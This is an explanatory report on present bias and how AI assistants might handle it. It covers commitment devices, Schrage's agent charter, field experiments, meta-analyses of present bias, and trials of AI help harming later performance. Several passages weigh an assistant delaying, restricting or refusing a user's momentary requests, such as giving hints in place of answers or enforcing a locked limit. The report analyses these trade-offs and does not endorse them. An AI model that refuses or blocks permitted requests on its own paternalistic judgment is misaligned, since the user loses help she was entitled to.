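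But the penalty falls only on the ill user, who did nothing wrong. Economists call this money-burning, since in the model the penalty benefits nobody. The 2006 paper concluded that with two possible states, the best arrangement never includes such a penalty. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* showed that it sometimes does, and that the penalty can fall on the person whose need is greatest. An assistant could do better than any fixed penalty if it could tell when the user was ill. She would then get 4 on ordinary Saturdays and lose nothing when she is ill.

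Amador and colleagues find that the best savings arrangement always includes a minimum that the person must save. Present bias leads people to save too little, never too much, so a minimum prevents the worst mistakes and leaves them free to choose any amount above it. Similarly, a user who worries about her report could ask for a minimum of three hours' work by Saturday night. She could decide on the day whether to start at nine or go to the afternoon film first.

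### What an assistant can do

An assistant can resist a request without refusing it outright, for example by adding a delay. If the user asks on Saturday morning for a cinema ticket, it could buy one for the late showing unless she cancels. If the wait is long enough, the leisure she would give up by working is no longer immediate, so working looks worthwhile to her again. Schelling notes that legislatures use the same method when they require two readings of a bill. A delay works against brief impulses, but a ten-minute wait won't stop an impulse that lasts all day.

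The assistant could also ask what has changed since Sunday. A user who is ill can say so in a few words, while one who just wants to see the film has to admit it or invent an excuse, which the assistant may not recognize as false. The assistant could record her answer and show it to her later, when she is calm, so that she can judge whether her exceptions were good ones. The record would also support the personal rules that Ainslie describes.

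Stronger measures need her agreement in advance. She could deposit $50 with a service that returns the money only if she finishes the report. Schelling notes that such bets are weaker when made with friends, because a real friend won't take the money. The assistant could also lock an option completely, for example by blocking a streaming site and keeping the password until Sunday.

In August 2026, Michael Schrage of the MIT Sloan School of Management combined several of these measures in a proposal for AI agents. In *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, he argues that an agent can be perfectly faithful and still serve the wrong principal, because by default it follows whichever self is typing. His main example is a chief financial officer who tells an agent to flag any contract renewal with a price rise of more than 5 percent before accepting it. At 11 pm, the officer tells it to push such a renewal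 through anyway.

The agent in his design relies on a charter of standing instructions that the officer wrote in advance. The charter sets out what the agent may do alone and when it must ask, and forbids it to treat the latest instruction "as automatically superior" to earlier commitments. The agent then records in a ledger that the renewal exceeds the threshold and that the officer asked for an override. It asks whether the officer has changed an assumption, a criterion for success, a constraint or a trade-off, instead of asking for a simple confirmation. If none has changed, it points that out.

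The third part is escrow, in which the agent finishes a piece of work but withholds it until the user submits a revised request. The revision must change one of the same four things. Schrage intends this only for important decisions. The ledger would also record how often the user accepts the agent's proposals without changes, and how far the outcome departs from the original commitment. An officer who revises one of seventeen recommendations defers to the agent 94 percent of the time. That could mean well-placed trust or exhaustion, so Schrage treats such figures as clues that need interpreting.

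Schrage writes that at 11 pm the agent neither complies nor refuses, but the renewal either goes through that night or it doesn't. If the offer expires at midnight, an agent that logs the conflict and waits for an answer has in practice refused. If the agent lets the officer proceed after one more message, it has added friction without enforcing the limit. The sample charter is closer to this second case, since it gives the officer the right to reconsider and reverse any decision. Schrage also denies that any self is sovereign, and says the charter gets its authority from how the officer wrote it, after reflection and at a distance from temptation. In effect, that still gives the planner priority, provided she has stated her wishes in advance. The paper is a proposal and reports no trials.

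The tools that AI companies offer are weaker. In July 2026, Anthropic released a test version of a feature that shows users how they use its assistant, Claude. Users can set quiet hours or schedule a reminder to take a break, and can dismiss both, according to Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026). The company describes them as reminders of the user's own preferences. The accompanying recap shows the user's most active day and peak hour, according to Anthropic's *See your monthly recap*. It could show her that she chats mostly after midnight, but it won't stop her. Some versions of Claude can also end a conversation, and may do so if the user explicitly asks, but she can open another straight away.

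A few researchers have tested language models as an aid to self-control. In *MindShift*, Wu and colleagues (2024) had a model write messages to discourage people from overusing their phones, based on where they were, what they were doing and whether they felt bored or stressed. In a five-week trial with 25 people, the messages reduced phone use by 7 to 10 percent compared with simpler reminders. That is encouraging for a mild intervention, but the trial was small and tested only persuasion. It gives little indication of how people would react to an assistant that refused their requests.

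### Limits that worked

The best evidence about commitment devices comes from field experiments with banks, employers and phones. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer customers a savings account that they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Apart from this restriction, the account had no advantage over an ordinary one. The researchers offered it to 710 randomly chosen customers, and 202 (28 percent) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group. That average includes everyone who turned the account down, so the effect on those who opened one was probably much larger.

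Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to open the account, as one would expect if the customers knew about their bias and were protecting themselves from their own later choices.

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a harsher commitment contract with smokers in the Philippines. Smokers could deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. Only 11 percent of the smokers offered the contract signed it. Smokers who were offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference remained in a surprise test after a year. If the offer affected only those who signed, it led about a quarter of them to quit. This is a good result for a habit as hard to break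 as smoking, although most of the people who signed lost their money.

*Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan 2015) is the study closest to this report's case. It describes a year-long experiment with data-entry workers in India who earned a fixed rate for each piece of work. The workers could set themselves a daily target, earning their usual rate if they met it and half that rate if they missed it. Setting a target could only lose them money, yet they chose one about 36 percent of the time. Offering targets raised output by roughly 2 percent. Workers also produced more as payday approached, and those who slackened most when it was far off benefited most from the targets. That pattern is hard to explain unless the targets helped with self-control.

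Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) studied phone use in *Digital Addiction*, an experiment with about 2,000 Americans. Some participants received an app that let them set a daily time limit for each of their other apps. They had no financial reason to use it, but more than three-quarters set limits strict enough to affect them. Over twelve weeks, the limits cut their use of social media and similar apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. Many participants could override a limit on the day, so limits can help people even when they can be overridden. The app was also free and took seconds to set up, which may explain why take-up was much higher than for the smoking contract.

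### Limits that failed

People can also choose limits that make them worse off. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John offered people in the Philippines an account that required regular deposits. Customers chose their own savings plan and the penalty they would pay for abandoning it. The offer greatly increased average savings, but 55 percent of those who took it up broke the contract and paid the penalty. John argues that the penalties were too small to overcome the customers' present bias. People whose answers suggested that they understood their own bias well were less likely to sign up, apparently because they could see that the contract wouldn't make them keep saving.

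The film example shows how a small misjudgement can have this result. Suppose the user still has her coupon just before the third Saturday, and sets a penalty for seeing the film worth 8 instead of waiting for the one worth 13. She would pay the penalty a week after seeing the film. She thinks her β is 0.55, so she expects waiting to feel like 7.15. A penalty of 2 would then reduce the value of giving in from 8 to 6.9, so it looks large enough. But her β is actually 0.5. On the day, waiting feels like 6.5 and giving in feels like 8 − 1 = 7, so she sees the film and pays the penalty. She ends up with 6, although she would have had 8 with no penalty. A penalty of 4 would have made her wait and left her with 13.

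This is a reason to avoid weak penalties, but a large penalty does more harm when the user has a good reason to break the limit. She may also be calm when she sets the limit on Sunday and misjudge how strong the temptation will be.

Signing a contract may also be weak evidence that someone needs it. Schilbach gives the usual argument that it does show a need in a lecture to economics students at MIT. Suppose a student agrees to pay a friend $100 if she hasn't finished a problem set by 5 pm on Friday. That makes no sense for someone who discounts exponentially, because the deal can only cost her money. So she must have a self-control problem and be at least partly aware of it.

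Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) tested this reasoning in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym. They offered some contracts that penalised going to the gym too rarely and others that penalised going too often. Many participants accepted the first kind, and about half of those also accepted the second, although few people can need help both to exercise more and to exercise less. They conclude that many participants had only a vague idea of what the contracts were worth to them, or perhaps wanted to please the people offering them.

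Taking a contract was also only weakly related to measures of present bias. Demand for the contracts fell when the researchers gave participants information that made them more aware of their self-control problems. The contracts did increase exercise, but Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering them left people worse off on balance. So an assistant shouldn't assume that a user needs a restriction just because she accepted one it offered. It could test her answer by describing the restriction differently or by asking again a few days later. A request she makes unprompted is probably better evidence that she needs one.

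Most people never ask for a lock. In *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (2015), David Laibson argues that the theory of present bias predicts strong demand for commitment devices only in special circumstances. Naive people see no need for a restriction, while sophisticated people may value flexibility more, as the user does if she is ill on 30 percent of Saturdays and a lock is her only option. Even a small price or inconvenience can cancel what remains of the benefit. Low demand is therefore compatible with widespread present bias, but an assistant that waits for its users to set limits will help only some of those who would benefit.

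Institutions often supply structure that people don't ask for. In *Private Paternalism* (2018), Laibson says he now gives his undergraduates two small problem sets each week, and he suggests separate deadlines for the topic, first draft and final draft of a term paper. Students know about these rules when they choose a course, though few would have set them for themselves. An assistant that set such deadlines by default would be serving a planner who hadn't asked for them, and would need the defence given earlier.

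Even a limit the user wants can backfire if it removes the wrong option. *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, a doctoral student with a β of 1/3. Her doctorate is worth 24 to her, which feels like 8 until she has it. Every route to it begins with a task that costs 6. After that she can do three tasks costing 2 each, two tasks costing 1 and 6, or three tasks costing 1, 3 and 7. The first route seems to cost 6 + 6/3 = 8, so she starts. She then changes her plan twice, each time to avoid a larger immediate cost, and finishes by the last route, at a total cost of 17 instead of 12.

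Alice's supervisor wants her to take the second route. If he removes the other two routes, the second feels like 6 + 7/3, or about 8.3, and she gives up before starting. If he removes only the task that takes 3 units of effort, she starts out expecting to take the first route, switches to the second and finishes it, so he needs to leave open an option she will never use. Belova and colleagues prove that finding the right options to remove is computationally hard in general, even if the supervisor cares about only one task. His solution also depends on Alice mispredicting what she will do, so an assistant that gave her honest forecasts couldn't rely on it.

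### What an assistant changes

Assistants make limits easier to set and enforce. Schelling noticed that if he vowed to do twenty push-ups before breakfast, nobody would have an interest in checking, so the state would have to reward informers. An assistant that already manages the user's calendar and accounts can check many of her commitments with almost no extra effort. It can also set a limit for a single afternoon, which a bank would hardly find worthwhile. If Laibson is right that a little expense or trouble is enough to discourage people, assistants could considerably raise demand for limits, and the popularity of the phone limits suggests that they might.

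An assistant can also fit the limit to the person. Albers and Kraft (2017), in *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning*, show why this is difficult with an example of two naive runners who have two weeks to train for a race. Easy training takes 1 unit of effort each week. Hard training takes 3 in the first week and 9 in the second. The race then takes 13 after two easy weeks, 1 after two hard ones and 16 after a mixture. Alice's β is slightly below 1/2, so she trains easily both weeks, for a total effort of 15. Bob's is slightly above 1/2, so he starts with the hard training and plans to continue it, but he switches to easy training in the second week, which would bring his total to 20. If finishing the race is worth 27 to each of them, Alice finishes and Bob drops out.

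Bob does worse than Alice, although he is less biased. A fee of 1/2 for switching would keep him on the hard programme, at a total cost of 13, and wouldn't affect Alice. A planner who knew only that β was close to 1/2 could use the same fee for both runners.

Albers and Kraft also calculate how much it helps in general to know a person's β. They measure this by the final reward people need to keep going despite the penalties. Penalties that work for everyone in a group whose β is uncertain require at most twice the reward that penalties designed for one known β would require. If a person's β also varies from day to day, the limit is 1 plus the ratio of her highest β to her lowest, so it is 3 for someone who varies between 0.4 and 0.8. An assistant that learned its user's β exactly could therefore reduce the reward she needs, but a well-designed general penalty might do nearly as well.

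An assistant's limits, however, are easier to escape. The assistant can refuse to move the report, but it can't stop the user from closing her laptop and going to the cinema. If it blocks a website, she can open the site on another device or ask a different assistant how to get round the block. Schelling had the same doubt about banning cigarettes for smokers who want to quit. He thought that even if they all voted for the ban, a black market would appear and they would use it. A company whose assistant refuses customers' requests also risks losing them to a competitor whose assistant doesn't. So the limits most likely to last are those that control something the user can't easily replace, such as money she has already deposited.

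An assistant can't know what will happen on Saturday, and it can't be sure whether the user is ill or only says so. It can reduce this problem by asking her on Sunday which reasons should release her from the limit and who should decide in doubtful cases. She might allow illness and family emergencies but not films, or let a friend approve any other exception.

It also can't guarantee that she set the limit freely. Schelling feared that employers, judges and spouses would demand binding promises from people about their own behaviour once such promises were possible. Schrage tries to prevent this in companies by letting employees write their own charters. The employer may check that a charter exists, that the employee agreed to it and that any departures from it are visible, but may not dictate what it says. But an employee who knows that her manager can see every departure may still write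 the charter she thinks her manager wants.

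## How large is present bias, and in which choices?

Whether an assistant should serve the planner, obey the momentary chooser or enforce limits depends partly on facts: how strong present bias is, how much it harms a user whose assistant obeys her, whether she judges better in advance or at the moment of choice, and whether the assistant can tell a biased request from a considered one. Planners may also make mistakes, and the assistant may itself favour patience or impatience. The strength of the bias comes first, because if it is slight, the two selves will rarely disagree about anything important.

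### What β means for an assistant

Suppose a user asks for something that brings her a benefit B now and a cost C later, and that she doesn't discount the future apart from her present bias. As in the crisps example, the two selves disagree only when B is between βC and C. The momentary chooser then wants it and the planner doesn't. If the assistant obeys such a request, she loses C − B by the planner's measure, which is at most (1 − β)C.

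For a later cost of 100, this gives:

| β | Benefits over which the selves disagree | Most that obeying can lose | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95 to 100 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 90 to 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 70 to 100 | 30 | 4.5 |

The last column shows the average loss over everything she might consider asking for, assuming the benefits are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. It equals (1 − β)²C/2. The loss grows with the square of 1 − β because a stronger bias makes disagreements more common and increases the average loss from each. A β of 0.7 is six times as far from 1 as a β of 0.95, so the average loss is 36 times as large.

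The same reasoning applies to unpleasant work, where the sacrifice comes now and the benefit later. In the earlier example, the user gives up leisure worth 6 to work on the report and later gets a benefit of 10, so she puts it off only if her β is below 0.6. With a β of 0.9, working on Saturday would be worth 9 − 6 = 3 to her, and she would do it.

The loss from a single request is at most (1 − β)C if the user correctly foresees its later cost, C. A naive user who postpones the report three times misjudges C each time, so this limit does not apply. A small bias can also lead to a large loss when choices are linked. For example, a sophisticated person with a β of 0.9 may take a growing reward in the first week because she expects to give in later anyway.

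### Measuring it

Many recent estimates use the convex time budget, a method James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger introduced in 2012. A participant divides a sum of money between two dates, and whatever she leaves for the later date earns interest. She does this about twenty times, with different interest rates and dates. Her response to the interest rate shows how willing she is to accept unequal payments, and her response to the length of the delay gives δ. If she takes more of the money early when the earlier date is today than when both dates are in the future, her β is below 1.

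Because people discount experiences rather than payments, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, asked Berkeley students to divide up tedious work rather than money. The students copied out lines of blurry Greek letters and completed rows in Tetris. In the first week, each student divided tasks between the second and third weeks. In the second week, when some of the work was due that day, she divided them again without seeing her earlier answers. The experimenters then picked one of her allocations at random for her to carry out. Everyone who finished received $100 in the seventh week, so postponing work didn't postpone the pay.

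Suppose a student has 50 tasks to divide between two days a week apart, and the unpleasantness of each task is proportional to how many she has already done that day. If she decides in advance, she splits them evenly, 25 and 25. If she decides on the first day, she stops when the last task that day feels as bad as β times the last task a week later. With a β of 0.9, she does 23.7 tasks on the first day and leaves 26.3 for the second, so a fairly small change in the schedule can reveal the bias.

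In the main analysis by Augenblick and colleagues, 80 students planned an average of 26.6 tasks for the earlier date but chose only 24.1 when the date came, about 9 percent fewer. A task took a little under a minute, so the average student put off about two minutes of work. The researchers estimated a β of 0.89 for these tasks. The same students also divided cash payments, for which β was between 0.97 and 0.99.

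Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, used similar work but let 100 participants choose how much to do at various wages. Participants chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was at any future date, which implies a β of 0.83. They also predicted their own later choices, and the predictions suggest that they understood only 9 to 18 percent of their bias, expecting to behave as if their β were about 0.97 or 0.98. People this unaware of their bias are unlikely to ask an assistant for limits.

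### What the combined estimates show

Estimates of present bias vary a good deal between experiments, so economists have pooled them. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates from 28 articles. The average β was about 0.95 overall, close to 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort.

These averages may exaggerate the bias if researchers who find none are less likely to publish. Chance affects imprecise studies most, so if results showing no bias go unpublished, the imprecise studies that are published will report more bias than the precise ones. Imai and colleagues found signs of this pattern, especially in the research on effort. Two corrections gave β values for effort of 0.90 and 0.93. A third, which extrapolates to a perfectly precise study, gave 0.993, or practically no bias. These calculations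 used only nine studies of effort, so the choice of correction matters a lot.

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, covered 86 studies that used a wider range of methods. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated β for money at 0.938 (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For everything else combined, including effort and food, they estimated β at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and found no sign of selective reporting. They also found that present bias is weaker for effort than for consumption, so β for consumption alone is probably below 0.75.

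| Source | β for money | β for effort | β for all non-monetary rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.89 | |
| Augenblick and Rabin | | 0.83 | |
| Imai and colleagues, corrected | Close to 1 | 0.90 to 0.93, or 0.99 by one method | |
| Cheung and colleagues, corrected | 0.94 | | 0.75 |

By the planner's count, then, an average user would lose at most about 6 percent of the later cost if the assistant obeyed her choices about money. For unpleasant work, the most she could lose is roughly 10 to 17 percent of the later benefit. For food and other immediate pleasures, the maximum is 25 percent of the later cost or more. The β of 1/2 in many textbook examples, including several used here, implies a far stronger bias than the average in any of these areas.

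The estimates are still changing. An earlier version, Cheung, Tymula and Wang's *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), covered 62 papers and reported a corrected β of 0.87 for money. It also found stronger bias among adults in general than among university students, who supply much of the data. Augenblick and colleagues suspect that their participants were unusually patient, because they had signed up to wait seven weeks for $100.

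The bias also seems to be strongest for rewards that arrive almost immediately. Imai and colleagues found that, for money, β was about 0.03 to 0.05 lower when participants received the immediate payment before leaving the experiment than when they received it later that day. They also cite an unpublished experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours greatly reduced the bias. If that holds more widely, an assistant that offered to start the film after lunch could remove much of the disagreement without refusing anything.

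### Differences between people

A person's β can differ a lot from the average of 0.89. Of the students who divided up both work and money, 56 percent were present-biased about work. Another 29 percent did the opposite, taking on more work when the day came than they had planned, and the rest were close to consistent. Some of this spread is probably noise, because each estimate comes from a few choices. But an assistant that assumed everyone had the average bias would push a sizeable minority in the wrong direction.

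The evidence is mixed on whether an assistant could learn a user's bias about work by watching how she handles money. Augenblick and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between a person's present bias about work and about money. In a study of teenagers in China, however, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found a moderate correlation between patience about food and patience about money. When the teenagers decided on the day, they took 7 percent more money at the earlier date and 4.2 percent more food, which reverses the usual ranking. Cheung and colleagues suggest that other careful studies may have found no bias for money because their participants were better off.

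### Paying not to go to the gym

Outside the laboratory, economists usually see what people do without knowing what they planned. Gyms are a useful exception because members choose a contract in advance. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England for up to four years. Those who chose a contract with a monthly fee of over $70 went about 4.3 times a month and paid more than $17 a visit, although they could have paid $10 a visit with a ten-visit pass. On average, they paid about $600 more over their membership than they would have with passes.

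Members made this mistake because they overestimated how often they would go. They expected to go 9.5 times a month but went 4.17 times. At 9.5 visits, a $70 fee is about $7.40 per visit, so the contract would have been a good deal if they had gone that often. Members who cancelled took more than two full months after their last visit to do so.

DellaVigna and Malmendier considered several other explanations. A sophisticated member might pay a flat fee because it makes each visit free, which gives her one less excuse to stay home. That could explain the high price per visit, but not why members overestimated their attendance and put off cancelling. Pressure from sales staff could explain the choice of contract and the late cancellation, but not the forecasts. Two explanations fit both the choices and the forecasts: members overestimated their future self-control, or they overestimated how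 easily they would fit exercise into their lives. The data can't fully separate these explanations and don't yield an estimate of β.

To serve the planner well, an assistant has to predict what the momentary chooser will do. If it had asked the members in this study what they wanted and taken their forecasts at face value, it would have signed them up for the expensive contract.

### Other explanations for the same choices

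People might prefer money now only because they don't trust the experimenter to pay later. Andreoni and Sprenger gave participants a researcher's business card in case a payment failed to arrive, and paid part of the participation fee on each date so that collecting a later payment was no extra trouble. With these precautions, they found almost no present bias about money on average. The experiments on effort avoid most of the problem, because a student who postpones her work isn't relying on anyone else to deliver it.

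A preference for certainty can produce the same pattern even if people trust the experimenter, because immediate rewards are usually also certain. In another experiment by Andreoni and Sprenger, participants favoured an earlier payment that was certain over a later one with an 80 percent chance of arriving. They were more patient when the earlier payment had a 50 percent chance and the later one 40 percent, although the later payment was still four-fifths as likely as the earlier one.

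Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, tested whether immediacy and certainty reinforce each other. Workers divided about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days ahead and once when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. In most experiments no choice is certain to take effect, because the researchers carry out only one of many. Each same-day choice in *Working Over Time*, for example, had a 9 percent chance of counting. When a user asks her assistant to cancel this morning's work, the effect is immediate and certain, so the standard estimates may understate her bias.

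Circumstances and tastes can also change between the plan and the choice. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated these changes from present bias by asking people on more than one date to choose between earlier and later payments. Present-biased people are more willing to wait when both payments are further off, and this shows even in answers given on a single day. If someone is equally willing to wait for near and distant payments on any one day but still changes her mind later, something other than present bias must be the cause.

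At least half of Halevy's participants stuck to their earlier choices. About half of the others had treated near and distant pairs alike, so present bias could explain the reversals of at most about a quarter of all participants. Among those who stuck to their choices, a quarter had treated near and distant pairs differently, as a present-biased person does. Many studies rely on questions asked on a single day, which can therefore misclassify people in both directions.

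This is weaker evidence about work than about money. In the second half of *Working Over Time*, the researchers let the students choose whether their advance allocation or their same-day one would be more likely to count. When the choice was free, 59 percent favoured the advance one. These students had earlier cut their same-day work by an average of 3.6 tasks, against 0.9 for the others. Students who had cut work because of an unexpectedly busy day would want to keep that flexibility, so the pattern suggests that many of them were guarding against present bias. But hardly anyone would give up 25 cents for that protection.

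Some people may put work off because they always expect to have more time next week. In a real-effort experiment, the economist Matthew Gibson and his co-authors compared this optimism with present bias by giving participants information about their past choices. The participants' responses were consistent with optimism and ruled out present bias as the only cause of inconsistency. An optimist can learn from a record of her choices that next week is rarely as free as she expects. This is another reason for an assistant to mention past postponements before it moves the report again.

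The most radical alternative is that people find delayed payments hard to value. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) tested this in *Complexity and Time* by offering participants immediate payments that required the same arithmetic as discounting. For instance, a participant might have to value a sum that shrinks by 4 percent in each of twelve steps, and then receive the result at once. Nobody had to wait, so neither impatience nor temptation could affect the answer. Yet participants' valuations followed almost the same hyperbolic pattern as valuations of delayed payments. The pattern was stronger in people who were unsure of their answers or chose inconsistently, and it grew when the researchers made the problems more complicated.

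Much of the apparent present bias about money may therefore come from difficulty with the calculation. That is less likely to explain the results on effort, because students faced the same problem in advance and on the day. Finding it hard would have given them no obvious reason to shift work consistently towards the later date.

An assistant can help with complexity by doing the sums, without overruling either self. But people who are unsure may also be easy to steer. Enke and Graeber (2021), in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, found that people who were nervous about making a mistake were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Such a user might accept an assistant's recommendation to save more just because she has no firm view of her own.

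### Which requests the evidence covers

The evidence is best for small, routine choices over days or weeks, such as when to do some dull work, whether to have a snack now or when to take a modest payment. The size of the bias depends on what the user will experience, even if the request involves money. The larger bias for consumption applies to ordering a takeaway, because the user is choosing food. If the choice is between a refund today and a bigger credit next month, the two selves will nearly agree on average, because that choice is about money.

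Writing a report is closer to the experiments on effort, but it takes hours and may affect someone's career, whereas the students in those experiments were rescheduling a few minutes of meaningless copying. Nobody has measured β in this way for rare decisions with consequences that last for years, such as leaving a job or starting a long course of medical treatment. The estimates also mostly describe people in ordinary moods, so they may not apply to a user who is furious or craving a cigarette. And the experimenters never argued with participants or offered to rearrange their week, as an AI assistant might.

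For the user with the report, the two selves would disagree only below 0.6, and the average estimates for effort are all well above that. If she really stands to gain 10 and lose 6, a typical person in her position would write the report. When she asks to postpone it, she may be much more biased than average, but it is also quite possible that the work has become harder, or the free day more valuable, than she expected on Sunday.

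## What does immediate help cost the user later?

If an assistant harms its users by doing what they ask, some of the harm should appear when the help stops. Researchers have looked for it by giving people a chatbot and then taking it away. In several trials, those people later did worse than others who had never had one. This is a real harm from obeying the momentary chooser, but it doesn't prove that the user was present-biased, because she may have known about the harm and accepted it.

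### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, each about 15 minutes long, with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, participants worked through fifteen fraction problems, and about half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers removed the chatbot without warning for the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so a skip suggested that someone had stopped trying.

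The AI group solved more of the early problems than the control group but fewer of the last three. The same thing happened in a larger experiment with fractions and in one with reading questions like those in American college entrance tests.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without help: AI group | Solved without help: control group | Gap in standard deviations | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
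|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment may overstate the true difference. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group could pass that test by copying the chatbot's answers. This rule and a simple attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group may have kept more of its weaker participants. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test everyone took before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

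The second experiment also recorded how people used the chatbot.

| Use of the chatbot | Share of the AI group | Solved without help | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no chatbot | | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, which suggests that asking for answers caused the harm. But participants chose how to use the chatbot. Those who ignored it beat the control group by 12 points, although neither group had help from AI. They were probably already more able or more motivated, even though the groups' scores on the easy opening problems didn't differ significantly. Similar differences may explain some of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

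Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. If so, help now could create a conflict between the user's two selves later. Suppose her β is 0.83, the lower of the two laboratory estimates for effort, and a task brings a later benefit of 10. When she decides whether to do it, she values that benefit at 8.3. If the effort feels like 8 on the same scale, the task is worth 0.3 to her and she does it. If a week of quick answers makes the effort feel like 9, the task is worth −0.7 and she asks the assistant to do it. Her planner would still want her to do it herself, since the benefit of 10 is greater than the effort of 9.

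Nobody knows whether the effect lasts, because Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot. They cite a trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates showed lasting losses after using AI in their coursework.

### A chatbot that gives hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on whether a different design would avoid this harm. It reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a tutor version that, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, gave hints without revealing the answer. A control group had neither.

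During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised students' grades by 48 percent and the tutor raised them by 127 percent. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the control group. The tutor removed most of this harm, but its gains in practice didn't carry over into better work without help. Because the researchers decided who got which version, this is stronger evidence for hints than the comparison in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

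Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a chess club experiment by two of the same researchers, Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, and Stefanos Poulidis. They chose chess partly because chatbots change too quickly for a long study. They concluded that students who regulate their own use of AI learn less in the long term. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports similar concerns from a June 2026 working paper on mathematics students, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, but cautions that a single study can't settle how much harm AI does.

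The tutor in Turkey followed the researchers' idea of what students needed, and nobody asked the students whether they wanted it, which is normal in a school. But if an adult asks a general-purpose assistant for an answer and it gives her only hints, it is refusing her request, and it needs some reason to think she wants to learn.

### Loneliness and wellbeing

Help can also have drawbacks unrelated to skill. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using a browser extension that blocked 36 services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2 percent of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

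Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for longer. This small effect would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. The same group saw more people in person and felt better supported. They didn't spend significantly more time socialising on average, but the gap between the groups widened over the fortnight. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

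Giving up AI had no significant effect on participants' mood, broader psychological wellbeing or time spent working. So obeying users' requests seems to have done them a specific social harm without making their lives noticeably worse overall. The sample was unusual, because everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, and people who relied on it heavily might have wanted more money. A quarter of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group, but a reanalysis that accounted for this gave similar results.

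The follow-up results may reflect a conflict between planner and chooser. People who had given up AI for two weeks reported using it much less than the other group did. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in actual use was not statistically significant. Those who had given up AI may have meant to cut down and failed, or they may have misjudged their use.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a larger but correlational study, *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026). It surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026, questioned 624 of them again in September and compared their answers with records of their use. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* that the time people spent chatting with Claude was almost unrelated to their life satisfaction, sense of capability, self-knowledge or relationships. People who used AI deliberately and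 felt in control of it scored higher on all four. The correlations ranged from 0.17 for life satisfaction to 0.36 for self-knowledge, so even the strongest accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in people's scores.

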